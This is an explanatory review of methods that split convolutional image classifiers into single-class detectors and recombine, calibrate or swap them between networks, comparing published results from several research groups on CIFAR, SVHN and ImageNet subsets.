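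Discarding the extra layers changes how the network behaves. A channel that the extra layers always multiplied by 0.3 during training now passes on its full output, and a filter that the mask would have switched off for a given picture stays on. To correct for this, Qi and colleagues' method merges the chosen detectors, adds a new output layer, and retrains the result for about five passes on pictures of the chosen classes. After retraining, their VGG16 detectors averaged 93.3% on selections of two to ten CIFAR-10 classes, against 94.6% for the ordinary network.

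MwT works only on convolutional filters. *NeMo* (Bi, Qi and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to neurons, so it can also split transformers. Across two transformers and four convolutional networks, its detectors were 58% smaller and 1.7% more accurate than those of earlier methods of this type.

### The comparison on VGG16

Ngo and colleagues compared MODA with MwT and with GradSplitter and INCITE, two methods that split already trained networks. The accuracies in the table are averages over many selections of classes, which for CIFAR-10 were all 1,013 selections of two or more. Selections with fewer classes are easier to classify, so the averages are higher than the accuracy on all ten classes. The sizes and overlaps are for CIFAR-10 and are given as shares of the original network's weights.

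| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Detector size | Overlap of two detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, not split | 95.2% | 78.2% | – | – |
| MODA | 94.5% | 78.2% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| GradSplitter | 94.7% | 47.3% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| INCITE | 73.8% | 39% | 52.0% | 51.0% |
| MwT without retraining | 47.9% | 6.8% | 52.2% | 50.5% |

On CIFAR-10, GradSplitter is as accurate as MODA, and MODA's advantage is size. On CIFAR-100, only MODA keeps the accuracy of the ordinary network. Guessing would score about 22% on the CIFAR-10 selections and 4% on the CIFAR-100 selections, so MwT's detectors are close to useless on CIFAR-100 in this test.

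But Ngo and colleagues deliberately left MwT's repair step out of the test, because retraining can hide the faults of the parts. That is reasonable for judging the split itself. Someone who wanted a working classifier would retrain, so for them the 93.3% that Qi and colleagues reported is a better guide.

Default settings may also have hurt the rival methods on harder data. Qi and colleagues chose the weights in MwT's loss separately for each network and ten-class data set, but Ngo and colleagues reused the published defaults. On MobileNet, a small convolutional network, MwT's accuracy before any splitting averaged 23.5% over three runs on a hundred ImageNet classes, with a standard deviation of 39 points. Those figures would fit one run that reached about 68% and two that did no better than guessing.

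Most of the difference in size between MODA and MwT comes from one block of weights. VGG16 has two fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons, and the weights between them make up about half of the network's 34 million. MwT copies this block into every detector, which accounts for nearly all of the detectors' 52.2% size and 50.5% overlap. Their convolutional parts are small, because keeping 17% of the filters in two adjacent layers leaves only about 3% of the weights between them. In ResNet-18, which has almost no fully connected weights, MwT's detectors for CIFAR-100 were smaller than MODA's (3% against 23%), but the accuracy of MwT's detectors without retraining was only 4.6%.

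Removing many weights also doesn't make the classifier much faster. The networks that MODA recombined for CIFAR-10 had 71% fewer weights than MwT's but needed only 6% fewer operations. Convolutional layers hold 44% of VGG16's weights but account for 94% of its arithmetic.

### A common front end

The overlap averages 1.4% but falls sharply with depth. In VGG16 on CIFAR-10, two MODA detectors share over 99% of the weights in each of the first three convolutional layers and less than 0.15% in each of the last three. Even with the added terms, the classes share the weights that detect edges and textures.

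The early layers hardly affect the average because they are small. The first three contain about 0.3% of the network's weights, although they do nearly a fifth of its arithmetic. MODA's detectors are therefore better described as branches on a common trunk than as ten separate networks. Deleting the late part of the cat detector should have little effect on the dog detector, but any change to the shared early layers affects all ten classes.

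Measuring overlap as a share of the whole network's weights also makes it look small whenever the detectors are small. The last column below instead divides the average overlap by the average detector size, which gives the share of one detector that another also contains. The third column compares the accuracy of the MODA-trained network with that of an ordinary one before any splitting.

| Network | Data | Change in accuracy (points) | Detector size | Overlap | Share of a detector in common |
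|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | −0.8 | 2.7% | 1.4% | 52% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | +0.7 | 5.9% | 3.4% | 58% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet, 100 random classes | +0.5 | 8.8% | 7.7% | 88% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet, 100 dog breeds | +0.1 | 7.9% | 7.4% | 94% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | −2.4 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 68% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | −2.0 | 22.7% | 14.6% | 64% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet, 100 random classes | −0.3 | 98.2% | 97.4% | 99% |
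| ResNet-18 | ImageNet, 100 dog breeds | +0.3 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 100% |
| MobileNet | CIFAR-10 | −0.1 | 8.9% | 4.4% | 49% |
| MobileNet | CIFAR-100 | +0.5 | 13.4% | 7.7% | 57% |
| MobileNet | ImageNet, 100 random classes | −0.2 | 84.3% | 79.8% | 95% |
| MobileNet | ImageNet, 100 dog breeds | +0.3 | 72.7% | 70.9% | 98% |

Even in the best cases, each detector shares about half of its neurons with another. On the ImageNet subsets, the separation largely fails. ResNet-18's detectors are nearly copies of the whole network, so recombining them unsurprisingly preserves its accuracy.

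VGG16 may not be an exception on ImageNet, even though its detectors contain only 8 or 9% of its weights. With larger pictures, its fully connected layers grow until the convolutional layers hold just 11% of the weights. A detector that kept most of the convolutional layers and very little of the rest would have about the size and overlap in the table. The published totals don't show whether this happened, but they are compatible with poor separation in the convolutional layers of all three networks.

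The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, since CIFAR-100 also has a hundred. Image size may matter, because a channel counts as active if even one position in its grid is non-zero, which is more likely in a larger grid. If so, a stricter definition of "active" might shrink the ImageNet detectors without changing the training. Similarity between classes also seems to matter, because in all three networks the detectors for dog breeds had more in common than those for random classes.

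### Groups of neurons that compete

MODA and MwT use the class labels to decide which pictures should activate the same units. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) does not use labels for this step. It divides a fully connected layer of 512 neurons into 4, 8 or 16 groups. For each picture, the network keeps only the group with the strongest total response and sets the others to zero.

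To keep one group from winning every time, they convert the groups' responses into a list of probabilities q for each picture and add this term to the loss:

average of H(q) − H(average of q), where H(q) = −Σ qₖ ln qₖ.

H is the entropy, which is zero when one group has all the probability and ln 4, or 1.39, when four groups share it equally. If each picture has all its probability on one group and each group gets a quarter of the pictures, the term is 0 − 1.39 = −1.39. If all the pictures have all their probability on the same group, it is 0 − 0 = 0. If every picture's probability is split equally among the groups, it is 1.39 − 1.39 = 0. Minimising the term therefore favours assigning each picture firmly to one group while spreading the pictures across groups.

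The groups came to specialise in broad categories such as dogs or vehicles. Among a hundred ImageNet classes, those from the same category shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance. The selected group carried 0.65 units of information about the class, out of a possible 1.39, compared with 0.04 in an ordinary network. Accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for the ordinary network.

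With four groups and a hundred classes, each group serves about 25 classes, so the groups aren't single-class detectors. With sixteen groups, each still serves about six classes, and accuracy fell to 56.8%.

Rossigneux and Haroun also switched off each group and compared the damage to its own classes with the damage to the others. In the last hidden layer, a group's own classes lost 27 points and the others lost 9. This 18-point gap was much wider than the 7-point gap in an ordinary network divided the same way. One layer earlier, the gap was 11 points in both networks, so competition had made little difference there to how much classes depended on their own group.

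Applying the competition to the first of the three fully connected layers lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, while applying it to the last two raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Each figure comes from a single run, but they agree with MODA's result that late layers are easier to separate than early ones.

The experiment also included a control in which the groups competed through the loss but all stayed on during training. The groups still specialised, but did not work well when the others were switched off. A group can thus be clearly associated with dogs and still depend on the rest of the layer, so a detector that has to work alone needs to be run that way during training.

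### Separate weights don't guarantee separate classes

Other methods concentrate connections within groups of neurons without reference to classes. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) penalised connections between groups during training, with little loss of accuracy in fully connected networks. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of the squared weights that lie inside groups. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network divided into two groups, this share was about 0.6, only slightly above the 0.5 for a random division.

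Golechha and colleagues then trained networks to raise this share. In a CIFAR-10 network with four groups, one group could recognise deer by itself, and the rest of the network could not. But when Rossigneux and Haroun used this method to train a network on ImageNet classes, the groups carried little information about the class, 0.05 compared with 0.04 in an ordinary network. The method keeps the groups' weights apart but does not determine which classes each group will handle.

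*Dynamical Batching* (2026) changes the order of training instead of the loss. It emphasises each class in turn, and the weight changes between classes come to concentrate in a small set of weights that stays much the same from cycle to cycle. This set might show where to split the network, although a weight that changes between classes isn't necessarily needed by only one class.

### What separation costs

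Over all 15 combinations of network and data, training with MODA lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on average. That average includes the ImageNet networks that hardly separated, which would be expected to lose little accuracy. Among the networks that separated, VGG16 and MobileNet lost less than a point or gained slightly, while ResNet-18 lost 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on CIFAR-100. MODA lengthened training by a third, and MwT lengthened it by 79%.

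An earlier experiment found a much larger drop in accuracy. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos added the average selectivity index of all units to the loss so that they could raise or lower selectivity during training. In a ResNet-18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering selectivity raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting they tried, and at a strong setting accuracy fell to about 25%.

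MODA may avoid this because it leaves the early layers shared. However, Leavitt and Morcos got similar results when they changed selectivity in only the first or the last three layers. The two penalties also differ, since the index compares a unit's average activity on different classes, while MODA compares whole patterns of activity between pictures. Computing the index for networks trained with MODA would show whether they are as selective as the ones that failed.

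Separation could also affect how well a network classifies altered pictures, which Ngo and colleagues did not test. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested their networks on pictures with blur, noise and similar damage. Less selective networks did better, with accuracy rising from 13.5% to 17%, and strongly selective ones did worse. The order reversed under adversarial changes. A network trained to separate its classes may therefore be less accurate on poor photographs but more resistant to attacks. The prediction about attacks is shaky, since other research found that adversarially robust networks rely on more neurons.

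Separating a network by class may also make new classes harder to learn, which the MODA experiments don't test. A network with one fur unit for all furry animals can reuse that unit when it learns to recognize foxes. If training has given cats and horses separate fur units, each unit may respond only to fur like that animal's, and the network may have to learn fox fur from scratch.

### What it says about ordinary networks

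MODA shows that VGG16 can classify small photographs even when classes share almost nothing in its late layers. An ordinary VGG16 trained on the same data reaches nearly the same accuracy but uses most of its filters for every class. So neither the network's design nor the task requires classes to share units in the late layers. The separate branches in a MODA network come from the added loss terms, so tracing its cat branch would not show how an ordinary network recognises cats.

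An ordinary network may still separate its classes in combinations of units rather than in individual units, and MODA's loss doesn't measure this kind of separation. Suppose two units have activations (2, 1) for cats and (1, 2) for dogs. Both units are active for both classes, and the cosine similarity between the two activation vectors is 0.8, which the dispersion term would penalise heavily. But twice the first unit minus the second is 3 for cats and 0 for dogs, and twice the second minus the first is 0 for cats and 3 for dogs.

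Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such combinations in ordinary networks. They trained recurrent networks on several tasks and tried to find two parts that each harm only their own task when removed. They scored the result with an index that is zero when removing the parts doesn't distinguish them. In one type of network, the index was 0.00 when the parts were sets of neurons chosen by activity, and 0.08 with the best assignment of neurons they could find. It rose to 0.37 when they allowed rotated directions and to 0.47 with more general combinations like the one above.

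They also separated content from style in image networks, but tested this by retrieving similar pictures instead of removing parts. Neither experiment involved image classes, which may be harder to separate than two unrelated tasks. If the same method separated cats from dogs in an ordinary VGG16, MODA's training would mainly be moving an existing separation onto single units rather than creating one, as it would be if the method failed.

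## Combining detectors and replacing weak ones

There are three ways to make a single-class detector part of a larger classifier: recombine detectors from the same network, run a donor network's detector beside the host network and use its score to replace the host's score for that class, or copy individual neurons from the donor into the host's layers.

Recombining detectors is the easiest, because their scores come from one training run and are already roughly comparable. Substituting a score works even if the two networks have different designs, since only one number passes between them, but that number has to be on the right scale. Copying neurons is by far the hardest, because the internals of the two networks have to be compatible, but it could produce a single repaired network that takes no more compute to run than the host.

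### Scores on different scales

Suppose a host network gives a photo of a cat a score of 3.0 for cat and 1.0 for dog. The host is generally bad at recognizing dogs, so its owner replaces its dog score with the score from a donor's dog detector. The donor's scores run four times larger than the host's, so its dog score for this photo is 4.0. That is the same weak evidence as the host's 1.0, but it is higher than the cat score of 3.0, so the patched network labels the photo a dog. Dividing the donor's score by four restores the right answer.

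When they developed CNNSplitter, Qi and colleagues found that one network's outputs could always be larger than another's. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because it compares a network's scores only with each other. If a detector from one such network replaces a detector in the other, its score then wins on every picture or on none.

They therefore normalise both sides before comparing them, using softmax for the host. For the donor, they run the detector on training pictures of its own class, note the lowest and highest scores, and convert each new score s to

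(s − min) / (max − min).

If the dog detector's scores on training dogs range from 2 to 14, the photo's dog score of 4.0 becomes 2/12, or 0.17. The host's cat score of 3.0 becomes 0.88, so the photo is again classified as a cat.

The two numbers now have similar ranges, but they still don't mean the same thing. A dog photo that scores 8, in the middle of the detector's range for dogs, gets only 0.5, so it is labelled a cat if the host gives "cat" a probability of 60%. The range also depends on the two most extreme training pictures. If one badly lit training photo of a dog had scored −10, the cat photo's 4.0 would have become 14/24, or 0.58.

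Ngo and colleagues train a *calibration layer* instead. It takes the list of scores o, in which the donor's score has replaced the weak one, and computes an adjusted list:

o′ = A·o + b.

For six classes, A has 36 weights and b has six constants. Training changes only these 42 numbers and takes three to five passes through the host's training data. In the example, the layer could learn to multiply the dog score by 0.25. Each adjusted score can also depend on all six original scores, so the truck score may change even though nobody replaced the truck detector.

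### Reuse within one data set

In 2020, Pan and Rajan tested recombination on four small fully connected networks. They compared every possible pair of detectors from each network with a new network of the same design, trained on only the pair's two classes. The pair was at least as accurate in 126 of 180 cases, and the average difference was close to zero. But some pairs did much worse. The combined T-shirt and shirt detectors were only 52.4% accurate at distinguishing the two garments, barely better than guessing, compared with 84.7% for a new network.

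Pan and Rajan repeated the test on ResNets in 2021, with six pairs of classes from each data set. The paired detectors beat newly trained networks by 6.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on ImageNet-200, but trailed them by 0.7 points on CIFAR-100. A difference in training data may explain the gain on CIFAR-10. The detectors came from a network trained on 50,000 pictures, while each new network had only the 10,000 that show its two classes.

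A simpler way to get a two-class classifier from a ten-class network is to keep the whole network and compare only the two scores of interest. This requires no splitting or further training, so recombined detectors are worth using only if they are smaller or more accurate than the full network used this way.

### Reuse across data sets

Detectors from different data sets work together much less well. In their 2021 study, Pan and Rajan combined CIFAR-10 detectors with CIFAR-100 detectors in 16 pairs, which were on average more than 12 points less accurate than newly trained networks. Each detector had kept evidence against the other classes in its own data set, but none against the other detector's class. Pan and Rajan repeated the step that restores such evidence, using pictures of the other detector's class, and the accuracy gap shrank to 7.63 points. The updated pairs averaged 89.8% accuracy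 and the new networks 97.4%, so the pairs still made about four times as many errors.

The 2020 study had found average losses of 5.36 points for pairs of a digit and a letter, and 8.28 for pairs of a digit and a Japanese character. Each data set numbers its classes from 0 to 9, and, strangely, the losses were much larger for pairs whose classes have the same number. These ten pairs, such as the digit 3 and the letter D, lost about 25 points on average with letters and 22 with Japanese characters, while the other 90 pairs lost about 3 and 7 points.

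The numbering is unrelated to what the characters look like. A new network distinguished 3 from D 99.5% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the detectors. The detectors' low score most likely comes from a fault in how the test combined or scored two detectors with the same number, though the results alone can't confirm it. If so, the averages overstate how much accuracy is lost when detectors are reused across data sets. Reuse still reduces accuracy, partly because some characters look alike, such as the digit 1 and the letter I, whose detectors scored only 57.0%.

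### Choosing the best detector for each class

With several networks to draw on, someone can pick the best detector for each class from any of them. Qi and colleagues tried this with GradSplitter. For each combination of network design and data set, they trained ten networks on different samples of the training pictures. They made the samples uneven on purpose, so that one network might get many trucks and few dogs. After splitting all ten, they tested the 100 detectors on a fifth of the test set, which they kept apart for this purpose, and chose the detector with the highest F1 score for each class:

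F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of a detector's yes answers that are right, and recall is the share of the class's pictures that it finds.

| Network and data | Best of the ten networks | Best detectors combined |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, CIFAR-10 | 81.0% | 86.3% |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 81.9% | 86.0% |
| Branched, CIFAR-10 | 83.1% | 86.9% |
| Plain, SVHN | 87.5% | 93.1% |
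| Residual, SVHN | 85.1% | 90.6% |
| Branched, SVHN | 83.2% | 90.2% |

The average gain was 5.2 points. For the plain CIFAR-10 networks, the ten winning detectors came from four networks, and none came from the most accurate network. The F1 of the dog detectors ranged from 35% to 77%. A network's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide for choosing among its detectors.

GradSplitter's composed classifier picks the highest detector output without calibration. This works, so mismatched scores are not always a serious problem, at least between networks of the same design whose detectors all have trained output stages.

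The comparison with the best single network unfairly favors the method, though, because the ten detectors together have as many filters as four or five whole networks. Each detector keeps about 44% of its network's filters, and detectors from different networks can't share units. A fair comparison would be with an ensemble of four whole networks that averages their answers.

Pooling the data would also have worked better. The plain and residual designs had reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 80% of the full training set. Picking detectors makes the most sense when people share their trained networks but not their images. Qi and colleagues also built classifiers for new tasks this way, which were on average 2.46 percentage points less accurate than networks trained from scratch.

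### Swaps that leave the host worse than the donor

The simplest repair is to swap detectors between two networks for the same classes, but the results are mostly discouraging. In 2020, Pan and Rajan used detectors from networks with four hidden layers to replace those from networks with one. They report that accuracy rose in only 10 of 40 swaps and fell by 0.76 points on average.

The donors were better networks in every case. For Japanese characters, the host's accuracy was 76.0% and the donor's was 83.6%, but the best swap reached only 76.9%. Pan and Rajan compare the detectors' probabilities without rescaling them, so a mismatch in confidence may have cancelled the benefit of the better detector.

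The 2021 swaps on CIFAR-10 did better but started from a low base. Splitting had reduced the accuracy of the host, a ResNet-32, from 85.3% to 78.6%. Replacing one detector with its counterpart from the donor, a ResNet-20, raised this to 80.0% on average and 80.9% at best, still below the unsplit host and the donor (87.1%).

The repair of the digit 5 is the exception. Replacing the detector raised the faulty host's accuracy from 96.82% to 98.66%. This is also higher than the 96.79% that the network supplying the new detector scored in the main tests. Replacing a detector makes sense for a host like this one, which is good at every class but one.

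Pan and Rajan also tried their four proposed repairs for Google's photo app on a stand-in dataset, ImageNet-200 with an added gorilla class and a class with pictures of people. Taking the gorilla detector from a better-trained network raised overall accuracy from 26.0% to 27.2%, while the other three lowered it to between 24.0% and 25.3%.

Overall accuracy on 202 classes is almost no evidence of whether the network still labels people as gorillas. The drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret. If the classes have equal numbers of test pictures, deleting the gorilla detector can lower accuracy by at most half a point, but accuracy fell by two points.

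### Patching deliberately weak networks

Qi and colleagues designed a harder and more realistic test, in which the donor could not replace the host entirely. Each CIFAR host had to recognise nine classes from CIFAR-100, such as apples and bridges, plus one class from CIFAR-10. The donor could recognise only the CIFAR-10 classes. A similar arrangement with house-number digits brought the total to 90 hosts. Each host had one of three faults: too few layers, training that stopped halfway, or overfitting, where a network fits its training pictures too closely and does badly on new ones.

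Qi and colleagues found that replacing the score for the shared class with one from a CNNSplitter detector raised that class's F1 by 7.5 points on average. With GradSplitter detectors, they raised it by 11.5 points. The table breaks down the GradSplitter results by fault, in percentage points.

| Fault in the host | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few layers | +11.1 | −1.9 | +3.9 | +1.6 |
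| Training stopped halfway | +25.4 | +17.5 | +24.5 | +2.6 |
| Overfitting | +14.9 | −0.7 | +6.0 | +1.4 |

Most of the average gain comes from hosts whose training stopped halfway, and the obvious fix for those is to finish training them. The patch also leaves these hosts as weak as before on their other classes. After patching, the plain CIFAR hosts in this group still recognised only 43.5% of the pictures from their other nine classes.

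For the other two faults, the patched host finds slightly fewer pictures of the target class but produces many fewer false positives. The normalisation may be partly responsible, since a middling detector score is outweighed by a confident host's scores. Half-trained hosts tend to be less confident, which would explain why recall rose mainly in those hosts. A host's owner could trade recall for precision in a similar way without a donor, by subtracting a constant from the host's own score for the class.

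Accuracy on the other classes rose slightly in 83 of the 90 hosts because the hosts stopped labelling some images of those classes as the target class. Replacing the target class's score doesn't change the order of the other scores, so accuracy on apples, for example, can rise only if the host stops labelling some apples as the target class.

### How much the calibration layer adds

Ngo and colleagues compared their calibration layer with CNNSplitter's normalisation. The hosts were copies of LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, and the donors were VGG16 and ResNet-18. The donors learned five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 or SVHN, and each host learned the other five plus one of the donor's. Half the hosts were overfitted, and half were underfitted, with only ten passes through the training data instead of 200. Both strategies used the same detectors from MODA, so any difference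 in the results comes from how they combine the scores. The figures are average changes in accuracy, in points.

| Hosts | Calibration: target class | Calibration: other classes | Normalisation: target class | Normalisation: other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, overfitted | +10.1 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, underfitted | +14.0 | +6.8 | +0.3 | +2.6 |
| SVHN, overfitted | +3.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
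| SVHN, underfitted | +2.8 | +1.2 | −2.1 | +1.4 |

Ngo and colleagues report that calibration gave an average gain of 12.04 points on the target class, but this figure covers only CIFAR-10. The average gain was 3.0 points on SVHN and 7.5 over all 40 replacements. They report +0.91 for CNNSplitter's strategy, while their individual results average +0.6 on CIFAR-10 and −0.25 overall. Calibration is clearly better by either set of figures, and it beat CNNSplitter's strategy on the target class in 39 of 40 cases.

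It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from the donor. In the underfitted CIFAR-10 hosts, the other classes gained 6.8 points on average and up to 10.2. Ngo and colleagues attribute this mainly to pictures that the host no longer mistakes for the target class, but normalisation also removes such mistakes and gained only 2.6 points. The calibration layer can also reorder the other classes' scores. Three to five more passes with a trainable output layer are substantial extra training for a host trained for only ten passes through its data.

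The overfitted hosts give better evidence that the donor itself helps. They already classify their training pictures almost perfectly, so a calibration layer can learn little from those pictures about the other classes. Accuracy on the target class rose by 10.1 points on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on the other classes barely changed. A layer that merely favoured the target class would have lowered accuracy on the other classes by labelling some of their pictures as the target.

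The experiments lack a control that trains the same layer on the host's own scores, without a donor. If that alone improved the target class by four points in the underfitted hosts, only ten of the fourteen points gained would be due to the donor.

A donor's detector may also lack evidence against the host's other classes, as in the tests across data sets. The host's classes included both cats and dogs, but the cat detector's donor was trained without dogs. This may explain why cats gained the least of the five CIFAR-10 classes, 7.2 points on average. But deer gained the most, 16.0 points, even though the donor was also trained without horses.

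### Why neurons are harder to copy

Copying a neuron means copying its weights, which work only with the neurons around it. The order of neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary, because swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. A layer of 49 neurons has 49! possible orders, a number with 63 digits, so two training runs will almost never produce the same one.

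Suppose the host's neuron 1 detects fur and its neuron 2 detects wheels, while in the donor the order is reversed. The donor's next layer has a cat neuron with a weight of −0.5 from neuron 1 (wheels) and 1.0 from neuron 2 (fur). If someone copies the cat neuron into the host with its weights in the same order, it wrongly gives fur a weight of −0.5 and wheels a weight of 1.0.

| Picture | Fur | Wheels | Cat neuron in the donor | Copy in the host |
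|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Truck | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

The copied cat neuron has become a truck neuron, and the scale of its output can be wrong too. With ReLU, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the original network's output, so the mismatch between scores can recur at every hidden layer. Neuron order also matters for the outgoing weights, since the copy has to connect to the right neurons in the layer above.

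*Neuron matching* looks for the correct order. Both networks process the same pictures, and an algorithm pairs their neurons to maximize the total correlation between partners. In the example, the host's fur neuron might have a correlation of 0.9 with donor neuron 2 and 0.1 with donor neuron 1, while the host's wheel neuron might have a correlation of 0.0 with donor neuron 2 and 0.8 with donor neuron 1. Keeping the original order gives a total of 0.1, and swapping gives 1.7. After the swap, the copied cat neuron receives its inputs in the correct order.

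Matching works only where the networks have corresponding neurons, and a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts may have no single counterpart in the other network. A more serious problem is that a host that is bad at cats may lack the features that cat detection depends on. Copying a whisker neuron is then useless without also copying the finer features that feed it, and the features that feed those. Continuing this down to the pixels would put the donor's whole detector inside the host.

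*Model stitching* doesn't need one-to-one partners. It runs the donor's early layers, translates their output with a small trained layer, and passes the result to the host's late layers:

scores = late(S · early(x) + b).

Training adjusts only S and b, so each input to the host's late layers can be a mixture of many donor units. Between two layers of 512 channels, S has 262,144 weights, far more than a calibration layer has. A stitch also replaces the front of the network for every class, so it is a poor way to repair a single class. Because S is trained, good accuracy after stitching doesn't prove that the two networks already represented cats the same way.

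The existing method closest to copying neurons merges whole networks. *Model Fusion via Neuron Transplantation* (Öz, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) prunes the least important neurons from several trained networks and fills the space with important neurons from all of them. Accuracy drops at first, but fine-tuning quickly restores it. The merged network then consistently outperforms each original network, although it has the same design and size.

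The combined network needs fine-tuning because neither parent has trained values for the weights that connect neurons from different parents. For example, if two adjacent layers of 100 neurons each take 50 neurons from each parent, 5,000 of the 10,000 weights between the layers have no trained value. The rest connect neurons from the same parent and can keep the values they had there.

Öz and colleagues compared their transplantation method with optimal-transport fusion, which matches the networks' neurons and then averages the weights of each pair. Averaging without matching would blend a neuron that detects fur with one that detects wheels. Transplantation needed less fine-tuning than optimal-transport fusion, ran faster and used less memory, and its accuracy was comparable or better. Matching therefore isn't essential if the merged network can train further.

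Neuron transplantation aims to improve a network as a whole, not to replace a single detector, such as the one for cats. Ranking the donor's neurons by their importance for cats would be a natural extension, but the fine-tuning afterwards would also change how the host recognizes other classes. It would also be hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the new neurons and how much from the extra training.

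### Simpler repairs

If a better donor is available, the first alternative to replacing a detector is to use the donor and discard the host. Qi and colleagues recommend this when the donor covers all the host's classes and does better on every one. In Pan and Rajan's swaps for Japanese characters and CIFAR-10, the donor alone beat every patched host by more than six points. Replacing a detector makes sense only if the host covers classes that the donor doesn't, or does better on some that both cover.

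Two networks with the same list of classes can be combined by averaging their probabilities. If the host gives a dog picture 60% for cat and 40% for dog, and the donor gives 20% and 80%, the averages are 40% and 60%, and the answer is dog. Averaging needs no splitting and uses the donor's probabilities for the other classes too. But it affects the results for every class, and the donor may reduce accuracy on classes that the host handles well.

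Fine-tuning the host means training it further with extra pictures of the weak class. This adds no computation when the host runs, and the host learns to distinguish the weak class from its own other classes, which a detector trained elsewhere may never have learned to do. The training must also include pictures of the other classes, or the host may get worse at them. Someone who can train a calibration layer already has those pictures, so fine-tuning the host's last layer for the same number of passes is the most obvious alternative to MODA's repair.

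| Repair | Labelled pictures needed | Training | What runs on each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted score, normalised | Weak class | None | Host and detector |
| Substituted score, calibration layer | All the host's classes | A few passes, one tiny layer | Host and detector |
| Donor alone | None | None | Donor |
| Average of both networks | None | None | Host and donor |
| Fine-tuning | All the host's classes | Host or its last layer | Host |
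| Merging by transplantation | All classes | Merged network | One network |

All of these methods also need labelled test images to find the weak class and check the repair. The two substitution methods need a donor classifier that someone has already split.

The main advantage of a detector over the whole donor is that it takes fewer computing resources to run. In the CNNSplitter experiments, a patch raised graphics memory use from about 1.7 to 2.6 gigabytes. The host and the patch can run in parallel, so the patch need not delay the answer, but the computer still has to run both.

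Pan and Rajan estimated that building and running a classifier from existing detectors emitted 18 to 24 times less carbon dioxide than training a new one, and 32 to 42 times less when they replaced a single detector. These ratios leave out the emissions from splitting the networks, which were high for ImageNet-200. The baseline is also training from scratch, and a few passes of fine-tuning would emit far less than that.

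A patch can be much larger than the network it repairs. LeNet-5 usually has about 62,000 weights. If the detectors in MODA's replacement tests were about as large as its other CIFAR-10 detectors, each had around 900,000 weights. A VGG16 detector also keeps nearly all of the first three convolutional layers, which need about 58 million multiplications per picture, compared with 0.65 million for all of LeNet-5. Anyone who has the computing power to run that patch could instead replace LeNet-5 with a much better network and train it on all six classes.
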